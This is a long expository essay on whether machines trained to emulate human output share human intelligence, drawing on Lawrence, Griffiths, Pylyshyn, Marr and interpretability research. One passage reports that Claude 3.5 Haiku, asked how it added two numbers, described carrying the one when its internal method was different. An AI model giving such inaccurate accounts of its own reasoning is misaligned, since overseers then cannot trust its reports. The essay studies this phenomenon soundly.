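# Whether AI trained to emulate human behaviour has the same kind of intelligence as humans, and what that means for human oversight

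## How machines learn human behaviour, and what a different kind of intelligence means

Most AI systems that people now talk to learned from records of human behaviour. Engineers collect what people have written, said or done and fit a mathematical function to it until the function produces similar output. The best-known example is the language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its answers can read as if a person had written them. Some researchers hold that once a machine's outputs match a person's, there is no further question about whether its intelligence is the same. Others hold that a machine could match people on every test and still be a different kind of intelligence, one that reaches its answers differently and fails in different situations. The disagreement matters in practice because supervisors have to guess where a system will fail, and their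 experience with human colleagues is a good guide only if the system fails roughly as people do.

### Lawrence's argument

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher who now holds a chair at Cambridge, made a compact case for a difference in kind in 2018. It comes to five steps:

1. Machines learn by fitting a function to data, often data about what people do.
2. The fit can become very close.
3. Human intelligence took shape under limits that the machine never had, above all the narrow channel through which people communicate.
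4. So even a very close fit is a different type of intelligence.
5. In many domains people care that a human is in charge.

Step 4 is the conclusion, and it depends on the three steps before it. Step 5 is a claim about what people value and could be true even if step 4 were false. Lawrence did not deny that machines would get good at emulating human behaviour. He compared them to plastic plants, which are hard to tell from real ones at a distance and serve many of the same purposes.

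Lawrence (2019) repeated the argument in a talk, *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap*, and described two differences between artificial and natural intelligence. The first is that artificial systems are more fragile. Evolution removes whatever fails, while engineers design for efficiency at a single task, so their systems break when the surroundings change. Lawrence thought better design might fix this. The second difference comes from human limits, and he thought it might never go away.

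Lawrence's charge of fragility is now dated. His examples of the single task were control, computation and chess, but Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that one language model can now do many different things. His argument from limits already grants the close fit at step 2, so better machines don't weaken it. Lawrence has kept to this argument. The University of Cambridge's *Community Insights* summary of a talk on his later book, *The Atomic Human*, again describes human brains as having great computing power but poor bandwidth.

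### Fitting a function to people

Step 1 is worth taking slowly, because a good deal hangs on what the fitting rewards.

To train a machine on a human activity, someone first turns the activity into numerical data. For a language model, the activity is writing, and software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each training example pairs the tokens so far with the token that a person wrote next.

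The prediction function takes the input and returns a guess. Deep learning builds a complicated function by feeding the output of one simple function into another, as in f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), with many more layers in practice. Lawrence compares this to a pinball machine. The ball's position at the top is the input, each row of pins shifts it sideways, and its position at the bottom is the output. The positions of the pins correspond to the model's parameters, of which a large language model has billions.

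An objective function then scores how far the guesses are from the record, with lower scores for closer guesses. Finally, the computer works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the score, adjusts them all accordingly, and goes on to the next batch of examples. In the pinball machine, this adjustment corresponds to moving the pins.

Here is the scoring on a toy case. Many people complete the sentence "She put the cup on the ...", and 60% of them write "table" while 40% write "shelf". The usual objective for text is the cross-entropy loss. For one person's answer, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. If the model gives "table" the probability q and "shelf" the rest, the average over everybody is

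L = −(0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q))

| Model's probabilities (table / shelf) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.693 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.673 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.696 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.984 |

The loss L is lowest at q = 0.6, where its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero. The best possible model under this objective therefore reproduces the human 60/40 split. Its loss is still 0.673 rather than zero because people disagree, and that number measures how much they disagree. Overconfidence raises the loss, so a model that predicts 70/30 does slightly worse than one that predicts 50/50, even though it correctly favours the more common answer.

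The formula contains two shares and one probability, but no term for how people chose the word. If people in one town picture a kitchen before they answer, people in another blurt out whatever comes to mind, and both towns split 60/40, then the loss, the adjustments and the final model are the same for both.

The objective neither requires nor rules out a human process. For a single sentence, the model could store the number 0.6. But it couldn't store a number for every sentence people might write, so it has to learn regularities, and Ku and colleagues argue that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events the words describe. Some of those inferences might work much as they do in people.

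Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that models learn from the finished products of human work, such as published papers and edited images, while the abandoned attempts and the objections from colleagues mostly went unrecorded. They conclude that more data of this sort cannot supply what is missing. This conclusion may be a little too strong, since people do leave some of their workings in forum threads and the edit histories of code. Still, a model trained on a published proof learns very little about the months of work behind it.

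### How developers make current systems

Companies begin building current AI systems by training a model to predict text. This stage is imitation, because the target is always what somebody wrote. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, using example requests with good answers and often people's judgements of which answer is better. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. If the task is a maths problem with a checkable answer, the reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have solved it the same way. This is one way a system can surpass the people it learned from. Some developers also reward individual steps of the model's written reasoning, as Richardson and colleagues describe, but they reward a step for being correct or making progress,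 not for being humanlike.

"Emulator" therefore describes the text-prediction stage well but the finished product only in part, so step 1 of Lawrence's argument applies less fully to a current system than to a plain text predictor. This doesn't support the claim that the machine thinks as people do, because a reward for results does even less than the cross-entropy loss to make the machine's process match the human one.

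### Same outputs, same process

"The same intelligence" can mean that two systems produce the same outputs, that they produce them by the same process, or that they work under the same limits. People often switch between these meanings, and much of the argument about AI and human minds is about which one counts.

Lawrence's favourite example of forgotten automation, the centrifugal governor, shows that a machine can produce the same output as a person through a different process. The governor closed a steam engine's inlet valve as the engine sped up. This had been the job of an attentive operator, but the governor did it without paying attention.

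Cognitive scientists distinguish between weak and strong equivalence, terms the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used some four decades ago. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also compute those outputs in the same way. Richardson and colleagues note that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only for weak equivalence.

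The philosopher Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, works through a small example. A computer takes a number n and returns

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

A second procedure computes the same product but finishes with + (2n − n). Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the first five numbers, then 126 for 6 and 727 for 7, and they agree for every number after that, which makes them weakly equivalent. For strong equivalence, Buller also requires that every intermediate state of one procedure correspond to exactly one state of the other, with the same transitions between them. These two procedures fail that test because the second has an extra step, computing 2n. If one procedure for a task exists, indefinitely many do, so nobody could tell from any number of outputs which of them a machine is running.

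(The example has another use. An observer who stopped at n = 5 would conclude that the computer just repeats its input. Weak equivalence is a claim about all inputs, and a model that matches people on a sample of cases has not yet earned even that.)

Buller takes the example from another philosopher, Flanagan, who accepted both procedures as explanations of what the computer does. Buller replies that they are rival hypotheses about the machine's inner states, and at most one of them is true. Accepting both is harmless for somebody who only wants the answers, which are the same either way, but not for somebody who wants to know what happens when the doubling step develops a fault, because only one of the two procedures will then start returning wrong answers.

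Evidence about the process behind an answer exists, but it has to come from something other than the answer itself. Buller cites a 1966 experiment in which Sternberg showed people a list of up to six digits, then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. A sensible search would stop on finding the digit. People took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference, which suggests that they scanned the whole list every time. The evidence for this is in the reaction times, because the yes-or-no answers would have been the same either way.

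Similar behaviour can come from different processes, which also limits what psychologists can infer about human thought from behaviour. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of the behavioural evidence for symbolic rules in human thought has lost its force now that neural networks show similar behaviour.

Pylyshyn counted two processes as the same only if they followed the same step-by-step procedure, using the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think that no comparison between a brain and a computer could meet this standard, or needs to. They rename it "hard" equivalence and keep "strong" for a match on seven broader features of problem-solving, including trial and revision, staying with uncertainty, and answering to other people. This makes the question testable, but they find the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision in honeybee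 swarms and slime moulds, so a match at this level is a long way from showing that a machine thinks like a person. At a very fine level of detail, however, even two people doing the same sum may not match each other. Any claim that a machine does or doesn't share the human process therefore needs to specify the level of detail at which they are compared.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) set out the three levels usually used to describe how a system processes information. Sorting a list of names illustrates them. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like, which here is the names in alphabetical order. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses. It might slot each name into place one at a time, or split the list, sort the halves and merge them. The implementation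 level describes what physically carries out the steps. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of Python code on a laptop and a person with index cards. The person and the laptop could well share an algorithm and differ only in implementation.

Richardson and colleagues equate weak equivalence with agreement at Marr's computational level, and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence with agreement at the algorithmic level. This is useful, but it leaves out part of what Marr meant by the computational level. Varma (2014) explains in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* that Marr wanted this level to cover why a system does what it does, meaning the problem that vision solves for the animal, as well as the mapping from inputs to outputs. Ku and colleagues explain the "why" by looking at environmental pressures for people and the training objective for a language model. On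 that reading, a person and a model could write the same sentence while solving different problems, since the person is telling somebody something and the model is predicting text.

There is some evidence that language models behave differently from people because they were trained to solve a different problem. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned from the training objective alone that language models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to be irrelevant. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures don't show what current models can do, but the pattern is odd and the researchers predicted it from the objective. Ku and colleagues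 also report that GPT-4 shared some errors with people, for instance in judging probabilities, so a different objective doesn't make everything different.

### Two meanings of "emulation"

The word "emulation" causes confusion because Lawrence uses it for matching what people do, while researchers who want to copy brains into software use it to mean nearly the opposite.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as also mimicking the inner causal dynamics that produce them. In the formal version, a system has a state x, a rule f that updates the state based on the current state and the input, and a rule g that turns the state into an output. A copy with its own rules F and G simulates the original if its outputs stay close enough to the original's. It emulates the original if F is also the same as f,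 allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition of emulation is very close to Buller's strong equivalence.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, apply the distinction to a language model that has learned from one person's diary. They class the model as a simulation, even though it may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there isn't one. They argue that a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain behind it. Lawrence's point about the narrow channel applies here too, because people can put only a little of what goes on in their heads into words, and the machine gets only the words.

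Below, "emulation" keeps Lawrence's sense: reproducing the outputs that people produce, with nothing implied about the process inside.

### Same limits

In his 2019 talk, Lawrence defines intelligence as the use of information to achieve goals more efficiently, with efficiency measured in resources such as energy or time. This definition covers how much intelligence a system has, but doesn't distinguish between types. He bases his claim that machines have a different type of intelligence on their lack of any constraint comparable to people's slow communication, which he measures with the "embodiment factor".

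If "type of intelligence" just means "intelligence under these limits", then step 4 follows trivially from step 3. The argument is informative only if the limits shaped how people think and a machine without them ends up thinking differently. A critic can accept the whole history and still deny that the machine would think differently. Two children can learn arithmetic in very different schools and still carry the one in the same way, so a machine with a different past might also have arrived at the human process. A Gresham College (2026) lecturer takes the opposite view of one apparent similarity. Brains also seem to predict and then correct themselves, but the lecturer calls the resemblance to language models superficial, since human prediction belongs to a living organism whose survival depends on getting it right. Both the analogy and the contrast need evidence to settle the question,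 starting with how the limits affected human intelligence.

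## The limits that shaped human intelligence

Lawrence's third step is the historical claim that human minds developed under limits that machines never had. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths has worked this idea out in more detail. Psychologists already studied particular mental tasks, such as sorting things into categories, by asking what an ideal solution would look like. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) asks what all the problems that people face have in common, and answers that people have to solve them with limited time, computation and communication. He derives a familiar human ability from each limit and pairs it with the mathematics he thinks best suited to studying it.

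| Limit on people | Ability that Griffiths derives from it | Formal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time: one lifetime of experience | Learning from a few examples | Bayesian inference and metalearning |
| Computation: one brain of fixed capacity | Breaking problems into parts | Rational metareasoning |
| Communication: no way to copy what is in a brain | Teaching, language and culture that builds up over generations | Parallel and distributed algorithms |

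### Limited time

People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing them all. Even without predators, people get well under a million hours of experience in a lifetime. A limited lifespan also affects when it makes sense to explore. Information is more useful to people who have many chances left to use it, so they should try things out when young and rely on what they know later, which may help to explain childhood.

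Machines can learn from far more experience than this. Griffiths gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained on over 400 billion tokens. Someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that much.

A learner with little data has to get the rest of the answer from somewhere else. Machine-learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Bayesian inference makes this bias explicit as a prior, p(h), which is how probable the learner thought a hypothesis h was before seeing the data d:

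p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

Suppose a traveller meets a large striped animal and it attacks. Either all such animals attack or only half do. A traveller who gave "all" a prior probability of 0.9 now puts it at about 0.95. One who started at 0.1 moves only to 0.18, and would need eight attacks to become as confident as the first traveller was after one. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as giving people useful biases, roughly as training on a large dataset does for a machine. Engineers have less need to build such biases into machines, because they can often collect more data instead.

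### Limited computation

A computer scientist can use more computers to solve a hard problem, but a person has only one brain for everything. Griffiths thinks this is why people set subgoals. He argues that intelligence doesn't require them, because a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end. Expert Go players have found some AI systems' moves alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. This doesn't surprise Griffiths, because the system chose each move for a small expected advantage many turns later, and there may have been no nearer goal to see.

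Griffiths's other example is the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians have proved that every starting position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. He pictures these short solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table, with little structure that anyone could learn. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, but their whole method fits in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side first.

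Rational metareasoning is the mathematics of this trade-off. The standard theory of rational choice tells an agent to take the action a with the highest expected value. A metareasoner also has to decide how much thinking to do, and picks the computation c that maximises

maxₐ E[u(x)] − cost(c)

Here u(x) is the value of an outcome x, and the expectation E uses the probabilities that the computation c produces for each action's outcomes. A driver who spends ten minutes finding a route that saves two has still lost eight minutes overall. Griffiths uses this trade-off to explain why people disappoint psychologists and impress computer scientists. The shortcuts people take cause the errors that psychologists see, but also let people handle a huge range of tasks on very little hardware, which is what computer scientists see.

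### Limited communication

The first two limits would matter much less if people could copy the contents of their brains. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be so bad for a system that had already passed its data to another copy of itself. Because people can't do this, they teach, write things down, and set up institutions, such as scientific journals, that outlast their members. Griffiths also cites the suggestion that people build sentences out of reusable parts because each generation has limited time to pass its language on to the next.

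The formal tools come from computer science, which already studies how large numbers of small processors can solve a problem together. One such algorithm, the particle filter, can be described in terms of people. Suppose half of a population of 100 believes theory A and half believes theory B, and new evidence arrives that is three times as probable if A is true as if B is. If young people choose whom to learn from in proportion to how well each person's theory explained the evidence, about 75 of the next 100 will believe A. This matches the 75% probability that Bayes' rule gives A, even though nobody did the calculation or held more than one theory.

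Griffiths acknowledges that all vertebrates face these three limits. The limits may separate people from machines, but they can't fully explain anything that people have and other vertebrates lack.

### The embodiment factor

Lawrence concentrates on communication and puts a number on it. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

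"Embodied" here means something like "locked in", because an intelligence with a high factor can share only a tiny part of what it computes. Lawrence's example desktop computer does about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations per second and can send about 10⁹ bits per second, where a bit is the information in the result of one fair coin toss. Its factor is therefore about 10. For a person, he uses an estimate that simulating a brain would take at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. He estimates that people talk or read at 60 bits per second, which he rounds to 100, so the human factor is about 10¹⁶.

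The human inputs are very uncertain. Only a year before, Lawrence (2016), in *What Kind of AI have we Created?*, had used 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed decades of measurements and concluded that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. Putting these figures into the formula gives quite different answers:

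| Inputs | Operations per second | Bits per second | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, Lawrence's 2017 figures | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10 |
| Person, Lawrence's 2017 figures | 10¹⁸ | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Person, 2017 brain estimate with Zheng and Meister's rate | 10¹⁸ | 10 | 10¹⁷ |
| Person, Lawrence's 2016 figures | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Person, 2016 brain estimate with Zheng and Meister's rate | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁴ |

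Estimates of the human ratio vary by a factor of 10,000, but even the lowest is a trillion times the computer's. If the ratio measures anything important, humans and computers differ greatly in it.

Lawrence later expressed the ratio as the time it would take to communicate one second's worth of computation. Lawrence's slides for *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* give 5 billion years for a person, alongside inputs of a billion billion calculations per second and 2,000 bits per minute. But those inputs give about 0.95 billion years, since 10¹⁸ divided by 2,000 is 5 × 10¹⁴ minutes.

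The notes for Lawrence's talk *Mind and Machine Intelligence* suggest where the 5 came from. He compares an ordinary speaker with Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who was almost completely paralysed by a stroke and dictated a memoir by blinking, at about 6 bits per minute. The text puts the brain at 16 billion billion calculations per second, which works out at 15 billion years for the speaker, matching the figure in the text, and 5 trillion for Bauby. The notes' table has 5 billion and 15 trillion, so the 5 and the 15 were probably swapped.

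The 16 billion billion looks like a slip too. Lawrence gives it as the speed of the UK weather service's computer, but it is nearly 500 times the speed his 2017 paper gives for the world's fastest computer. If he meant 16 million billion, the speaker would need about 15 million years to explain one second's thought. That is still long enough to support Lawrence's point, but the 5 billion figure shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

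### Operations and bits

A more serious problem is that the ratio divides operations by bits. To turn it into years, Lawrence has to assume that every operation produces one bit worth communicating. That assumption fails for a computer that adds 2 and 2 a billion times, because it performs a billion operations without producing any new information.

The number for the brain is also an estimate of the computing needed to simulate one, which may have little to do with how much information the brain has to communicate. Simulating every molecule of air in a room would take an enormous number of operations too, even though the air does not think. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, which is more useful for this purpose. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a research funder,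 he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would suffice. That is a thousandth of Lawrence's 2017 input, and Carlsmith reached it after consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods of estimation, so it is not precise either.

The factor is best read as a rough comparison. Computers can send each other much of their working state, which people can't do.

### How fast people think

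Lawrence's comparison with Bauby suggests that humans think quickly but communicate slowly, but Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests that deliberate thinking is itself slow.

They estimate how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The fingers don't seem to be the bottleneck, because people are not much faster when they only have to look. In blindfold Rubik's cube events, competitors study the cube and then solve it without seeing it. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per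 second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

The rates in their review range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising strings of binary digits, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects. That difference is small compared with the billion or so bits per second that the senses deliver. Zheng and Meister infer that the brain discards nearly all of its input before making any decision, and they acknowledge that nobody knows why. They call the belief that people think far more than they can express the "Musk illusion", after Elon Musk's hope that brain implants will let people communicate faster. They predict that his implant would carry about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead.

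If they are right, most people are much less locked in than Bauby was. He could think faster than he could communicate by blinking, whereas most people can speak about as fast as they think. Lawrence's ratio for humans falls to near 1 if its numerator is the rate of deliberate thought instead of the computation needed to simulate neurons.

The measurements leave a lot out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei considered the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of turning one face of a cube, where the placing of the fingers, the grip and the small corrections by touch aren't counted. The person decides only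 to make the turn, and practised movements, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism handle the rest. So the brain and body may be doing an immense amount of work, but much of it doesn't consist of thoughts waiting to be expressed. Jiang leaves open whether there is also a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, since nobody has measured one.

None of this affects Griffiths's version of the limit, which requires only that people can't copy their brains. Zheng and Meister calculate that somebody who took in 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would learn less than 4 gigabytes. Passing it all on at the same speed would take another 100 years.

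### From a narrow channel to empathy

Lawrence tries to derive some of the most distinctively human features of thought from the ratio, but the later steps of his argument are less secure than the earlier ones.

He begins by observing that people do better if they can predict what others will do, and that talking helps with this. Because they can say so little, they benefit from thinking hard about what to say. Since nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly, each person has to keep their own model of what others know and want. A speaker with a good model of the listener can leave out whatever the listener will infer.

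The playwright Beau Willimon gave Lawrence an example. Someone whose partner's mother has been seriously ill comes home, finds the partner sitting silently on the sofa, and goes straight to the kitchen to make the partner's favourite hot drink. The partner hears the kettle boil and bursts into tears, knowing that the other person has understood. The sound of the kettle contains almost no information, but the couple share so much context that it is enough to convey this understanding.

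This part of the argument is quite plausible. Jiang, who disputes the locked-in picture, also points out that a short sentence can convey a lot because speakers share a language, a history and a situation. But a narrow channel can't produce empathy on its own. Zheng and Meister calculated from another team's measurements that a tethered fly, turning in response to what it sees, puts out about 0.6 bits per second, roughly a hundredth of what one neuron in its visual system carries. That is a very narrow channel, yet flies aren't known to show empathy. The channel presumably matters only for creatures that already depend on understanding each other.

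Lawrence then suggests that people also need a model of themselves to predict how they would react in situations they haven't met yet. This model has to fit inside the person it describes, so it must leave things out, and Lawrence thinks conscious deliberation may be partly this simplified self-model at work. He even says that consciousness itself could arguably result from people's inability to share their mental states directly. He presents this as speculation and offers no experiment for it. His reasoning also has a gap. He says that a creature would need a self-model even if there were no other intelligences around, so the narrow channel can't be what makes the self-model necessary.

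It is also less clear now than in 2017 that machines escape the narrow channel. Lawrence's billion bits per second is the rate between two computers, but a language model writing for a person can communicate only as fast as the person can read. If it does 10¹⁵ operations per second and sends 50 bits per second of readable text, its embodiment factor is 2 × 10¹³, which is in the human range. Such a system would also benefit from guessing what its reader already knows. We would need experiments to find out whether training makes it do this, and whether it does it the way people do. In *Mind and Machine Intelligence* Lawrence said that a computer couldn't understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" because it had no adequate model of human life. Today's chatbots can explain the story easily, but that proves little by itself, because the story is famous and their training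 text contains many explanations of it.

### Digital copies and mortal brains

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) contrasts machines with brains. He calls a computation "mortal" if it relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, as a brain's does. What such a system has learned is useless on any other hardware, so the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. The only way to save some of it is for a younger system to imitate the older one's outputs, and Hinton describes this kind of education as slow and painful.

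A digital model is a list of numbers that will run on any suitable computer. Thousands of copies can therefore train on different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging their numbers. Suppose one of these numbers starts at 0.50 in two identical copies, and training would raise it to 0.54 in one copy and leave it unchanged in the other. Averaging sets it to 0.52 in both, so each copy now reflects data that only the other has seen. Two people can't do this because no connection in one brain corresponds to a particular connection in the other. According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton told an interviewer that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time. At 10 bits per second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to exchange that much.

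This is probably the clearest difference between the two cases, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power. But it applies only to copies of the same model. Two models with different designs can't average their parameters, so one has to learn from the other's outputs, as a pupil learns from a teacher. A language model has to learn from people in the same way, so the fitting described earlier is Hinton's slow method of teaching, applied to the writing of millions of people.

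Pooling also spreads knowledge between copies without determining how a single copy works out an answer. Identical twins who could merge their memories every night would soon know much more than other people, but they might still do long division the way they learned it at school.

### Limits on machines

*Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) argues that scarcity made human intelligence efficient and creative, while current AI faces virtually no restrictions on data, time, computing power or energy. But the paper also says that AI's performance comes at a considerable cost and that new data are becoming scarce, both of which seem to be restrictions.

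A company that runs a language model for millions of users pays for every step of computation, so it wants the model to spend no more computation on an answer than the answer is worth. This is Griffiths's metareasoning problem, with the cost of electricity in place of mental fatigue. Time is also limited, since a driverless car has to brake in time even if its computer could work out a better response with another minute. And a language model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, so on a long enough job something has to be left out or summarised. These limits are mostly much looser than the human ones and, unlike the limits of a brain, can often be loosened further by spending money.

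Griffiths regards the problems people face as a small subset of those that machines might face, but he allows that some machines' problems could fall within that subset. His example is a space probe that has to act on its own, with little power and a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth. He would expect such a probe to have much in common with people. On his account, an intelligence differs because of the job it has to do rather than because it runs on silicon, so a machine with a sufficiently human job might turn out fairly human. This conclusion is weaker than Lawrence's and easier to defend.

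### Other routes to the same ability

A machine without the human limits might also get the same abilities some other way.

Learning from a few examples shows how this can happen. Metalearning, one of the tools on Griffiths's own list, trains a system on many small tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. One version starts from parameters θ and lets the system take a single learning step on each task t, giving new parameters

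φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

where Lₜ is the error on task t, ∇Lₜ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. An outer loop then adjusts θ to make the total error after that step, the sum of Lₜ(φₜ), as small as possible. The outer loop can run through any number of tasks. At the end of it the system can learn the next task from very little data, without ever having been short of data itself.

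Griffiths uses GPT-3 as an example of a system that learned from far more text than any person could. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Computers can also use subgoals. A programmer can give a computer the booklet method for the Rubik's cube, and current language models often write out intermediate steps on the way to an answer.

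Lawrence could reply that these are only similarities in performance, and he could be right. But then the evidence for a different kind of intelligence has to come from how the machine works, and its lack of human limits isn't enough on its own.

### Human limits in the data

Language models learned from people who had these limits. If languages use reusable parts because people had limited time to pass them on, a model that learns a language learns those parts too, even though it never faced the same time limit. Most writing about how to solve a Rubik's cube explains some version of the booklet method, so a model trained on that writing will probably start with the subgoals people use.

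AI picks up less welcome human traits in the same way. Lawrence noted in 2017 that data about people reflect their prejudices, so a machine's predictions will too. The predictions will also reflect the errors people make when they take shortcuts, since those are in the text as well.

The third step of Lawrence's argument needs a qualification. The machine never had human limits, but those limits shaped much of its training material, so it may have picked up habits that only make sense for a creature with one small brain and slow speech. Reinforcement learning can remove such habits if another way of solving a problem scores better. We can't tell from the model's origins whether it has them.

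## Why matching outputs does not settle the process behind them

A model's answers alone don't show how it works. Buller's two formulas gave the same answers by different steps, and a finite set of answers also fits procedures that would give different answers to the next question.

### Two ways to add

Suppose an engineer wants to build a machine that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible sums, so the engineer could store all the answers in a table. To add 36 and 59, the machine would go to row 36 and column 59 and read off 95. Another engineer might build in the method that children learn at school. That machine would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. It would need only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

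An examiner who asked both machines all 10,000 questions would get identical answers. If the examiner then asked for 100 + 1, the carrying machine would work out 101 without new instructions, but the table has no row for 100. The table machine might return nothing, the nearest entry, or 5, depending on how its builder handled missing entries.

The 5 comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose argument Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply to language models. Kripke imagined somebody who had never added a number as large as 57, and defined an operation called "quus":

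x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum this person has done fits quus as well as plus, so we can't tell from those sums which operation the person was using, or whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5. A model's training data are a finite record of the same sort, and testing the model on new cases extends that record but still leaves it finite.

The training data alone can't determine what a network does with a new case. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem to this effect. If any function could have produced the data, no learning method beats any other on average on unseen cases. A method can do well on some problems only because of its inductive bias. In a neural network, this bias comes from the design, how engineers encode the inputs, and the small adjustments made during training. Training ends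 up at a procedure that these factors make easy to reach, whether or not people use it.

Kripke's puzzle applies to people too, since everyone has done only a finite number of additions. His answer was that a use of "plus" counts as correct if other speakers do not correct it. Barman and colleagues reply that a model taking a test is checked only against a fixed list of answers, though developers and users do correct models at other times. They also point out that correction determines which answer is right without showing what produced it. None of this shows that a machine's process differs from a person's.

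### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes look inside the network instead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes doing this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. The researchers identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features influenced others as the model produced an answer.

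To add 36 and 59, the network estimated the rough size of the answer along one path, worked out its last digit exactly along a parallel path, and combined the two. The researchers had considered both of the machines above, the memorised table and the schoolbook method, but found neither. Suppose the estimate is about 92. Since 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, the candidates include 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer, and no step involves carrying a one, as the schoolbook method does.

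When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such a guide. If so, the explanation is another humanlike output and may be no better evidence of the process than the answer itself.

People also estimate, and most of them know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, so both parts of the model's method are familiar. The researchers showed that this method differs from the one in the model's own explanation. They didn't study people doing the same sum, so their result doesn't establish that the model adds in a way no person would.

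Anthropic acknowledges that the method behind this finding captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) calls the evidence suggestive rather than definitive.

The process may also change when a model writes out its working. Dalton studied three successive training stages of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on sums of up to six digits. Working written by the final version, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, led to more correct answers even when the two earlier versions finished it. Blocking the final version's access to the steps about carrying changed its later predictions more than blocking comparable random steps did. A model could therefore estimate the sum when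 it answers at once and rely at least partly on carrying when it writes out the steps, much as people use different methods in their heads and on paper.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues used data about planets. Their test was cleaner because the law behind the data is known, but their network didn't learn from people, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about human thought.

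Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, then trained a transformer, the type of network used for most language models, to predict each next position. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

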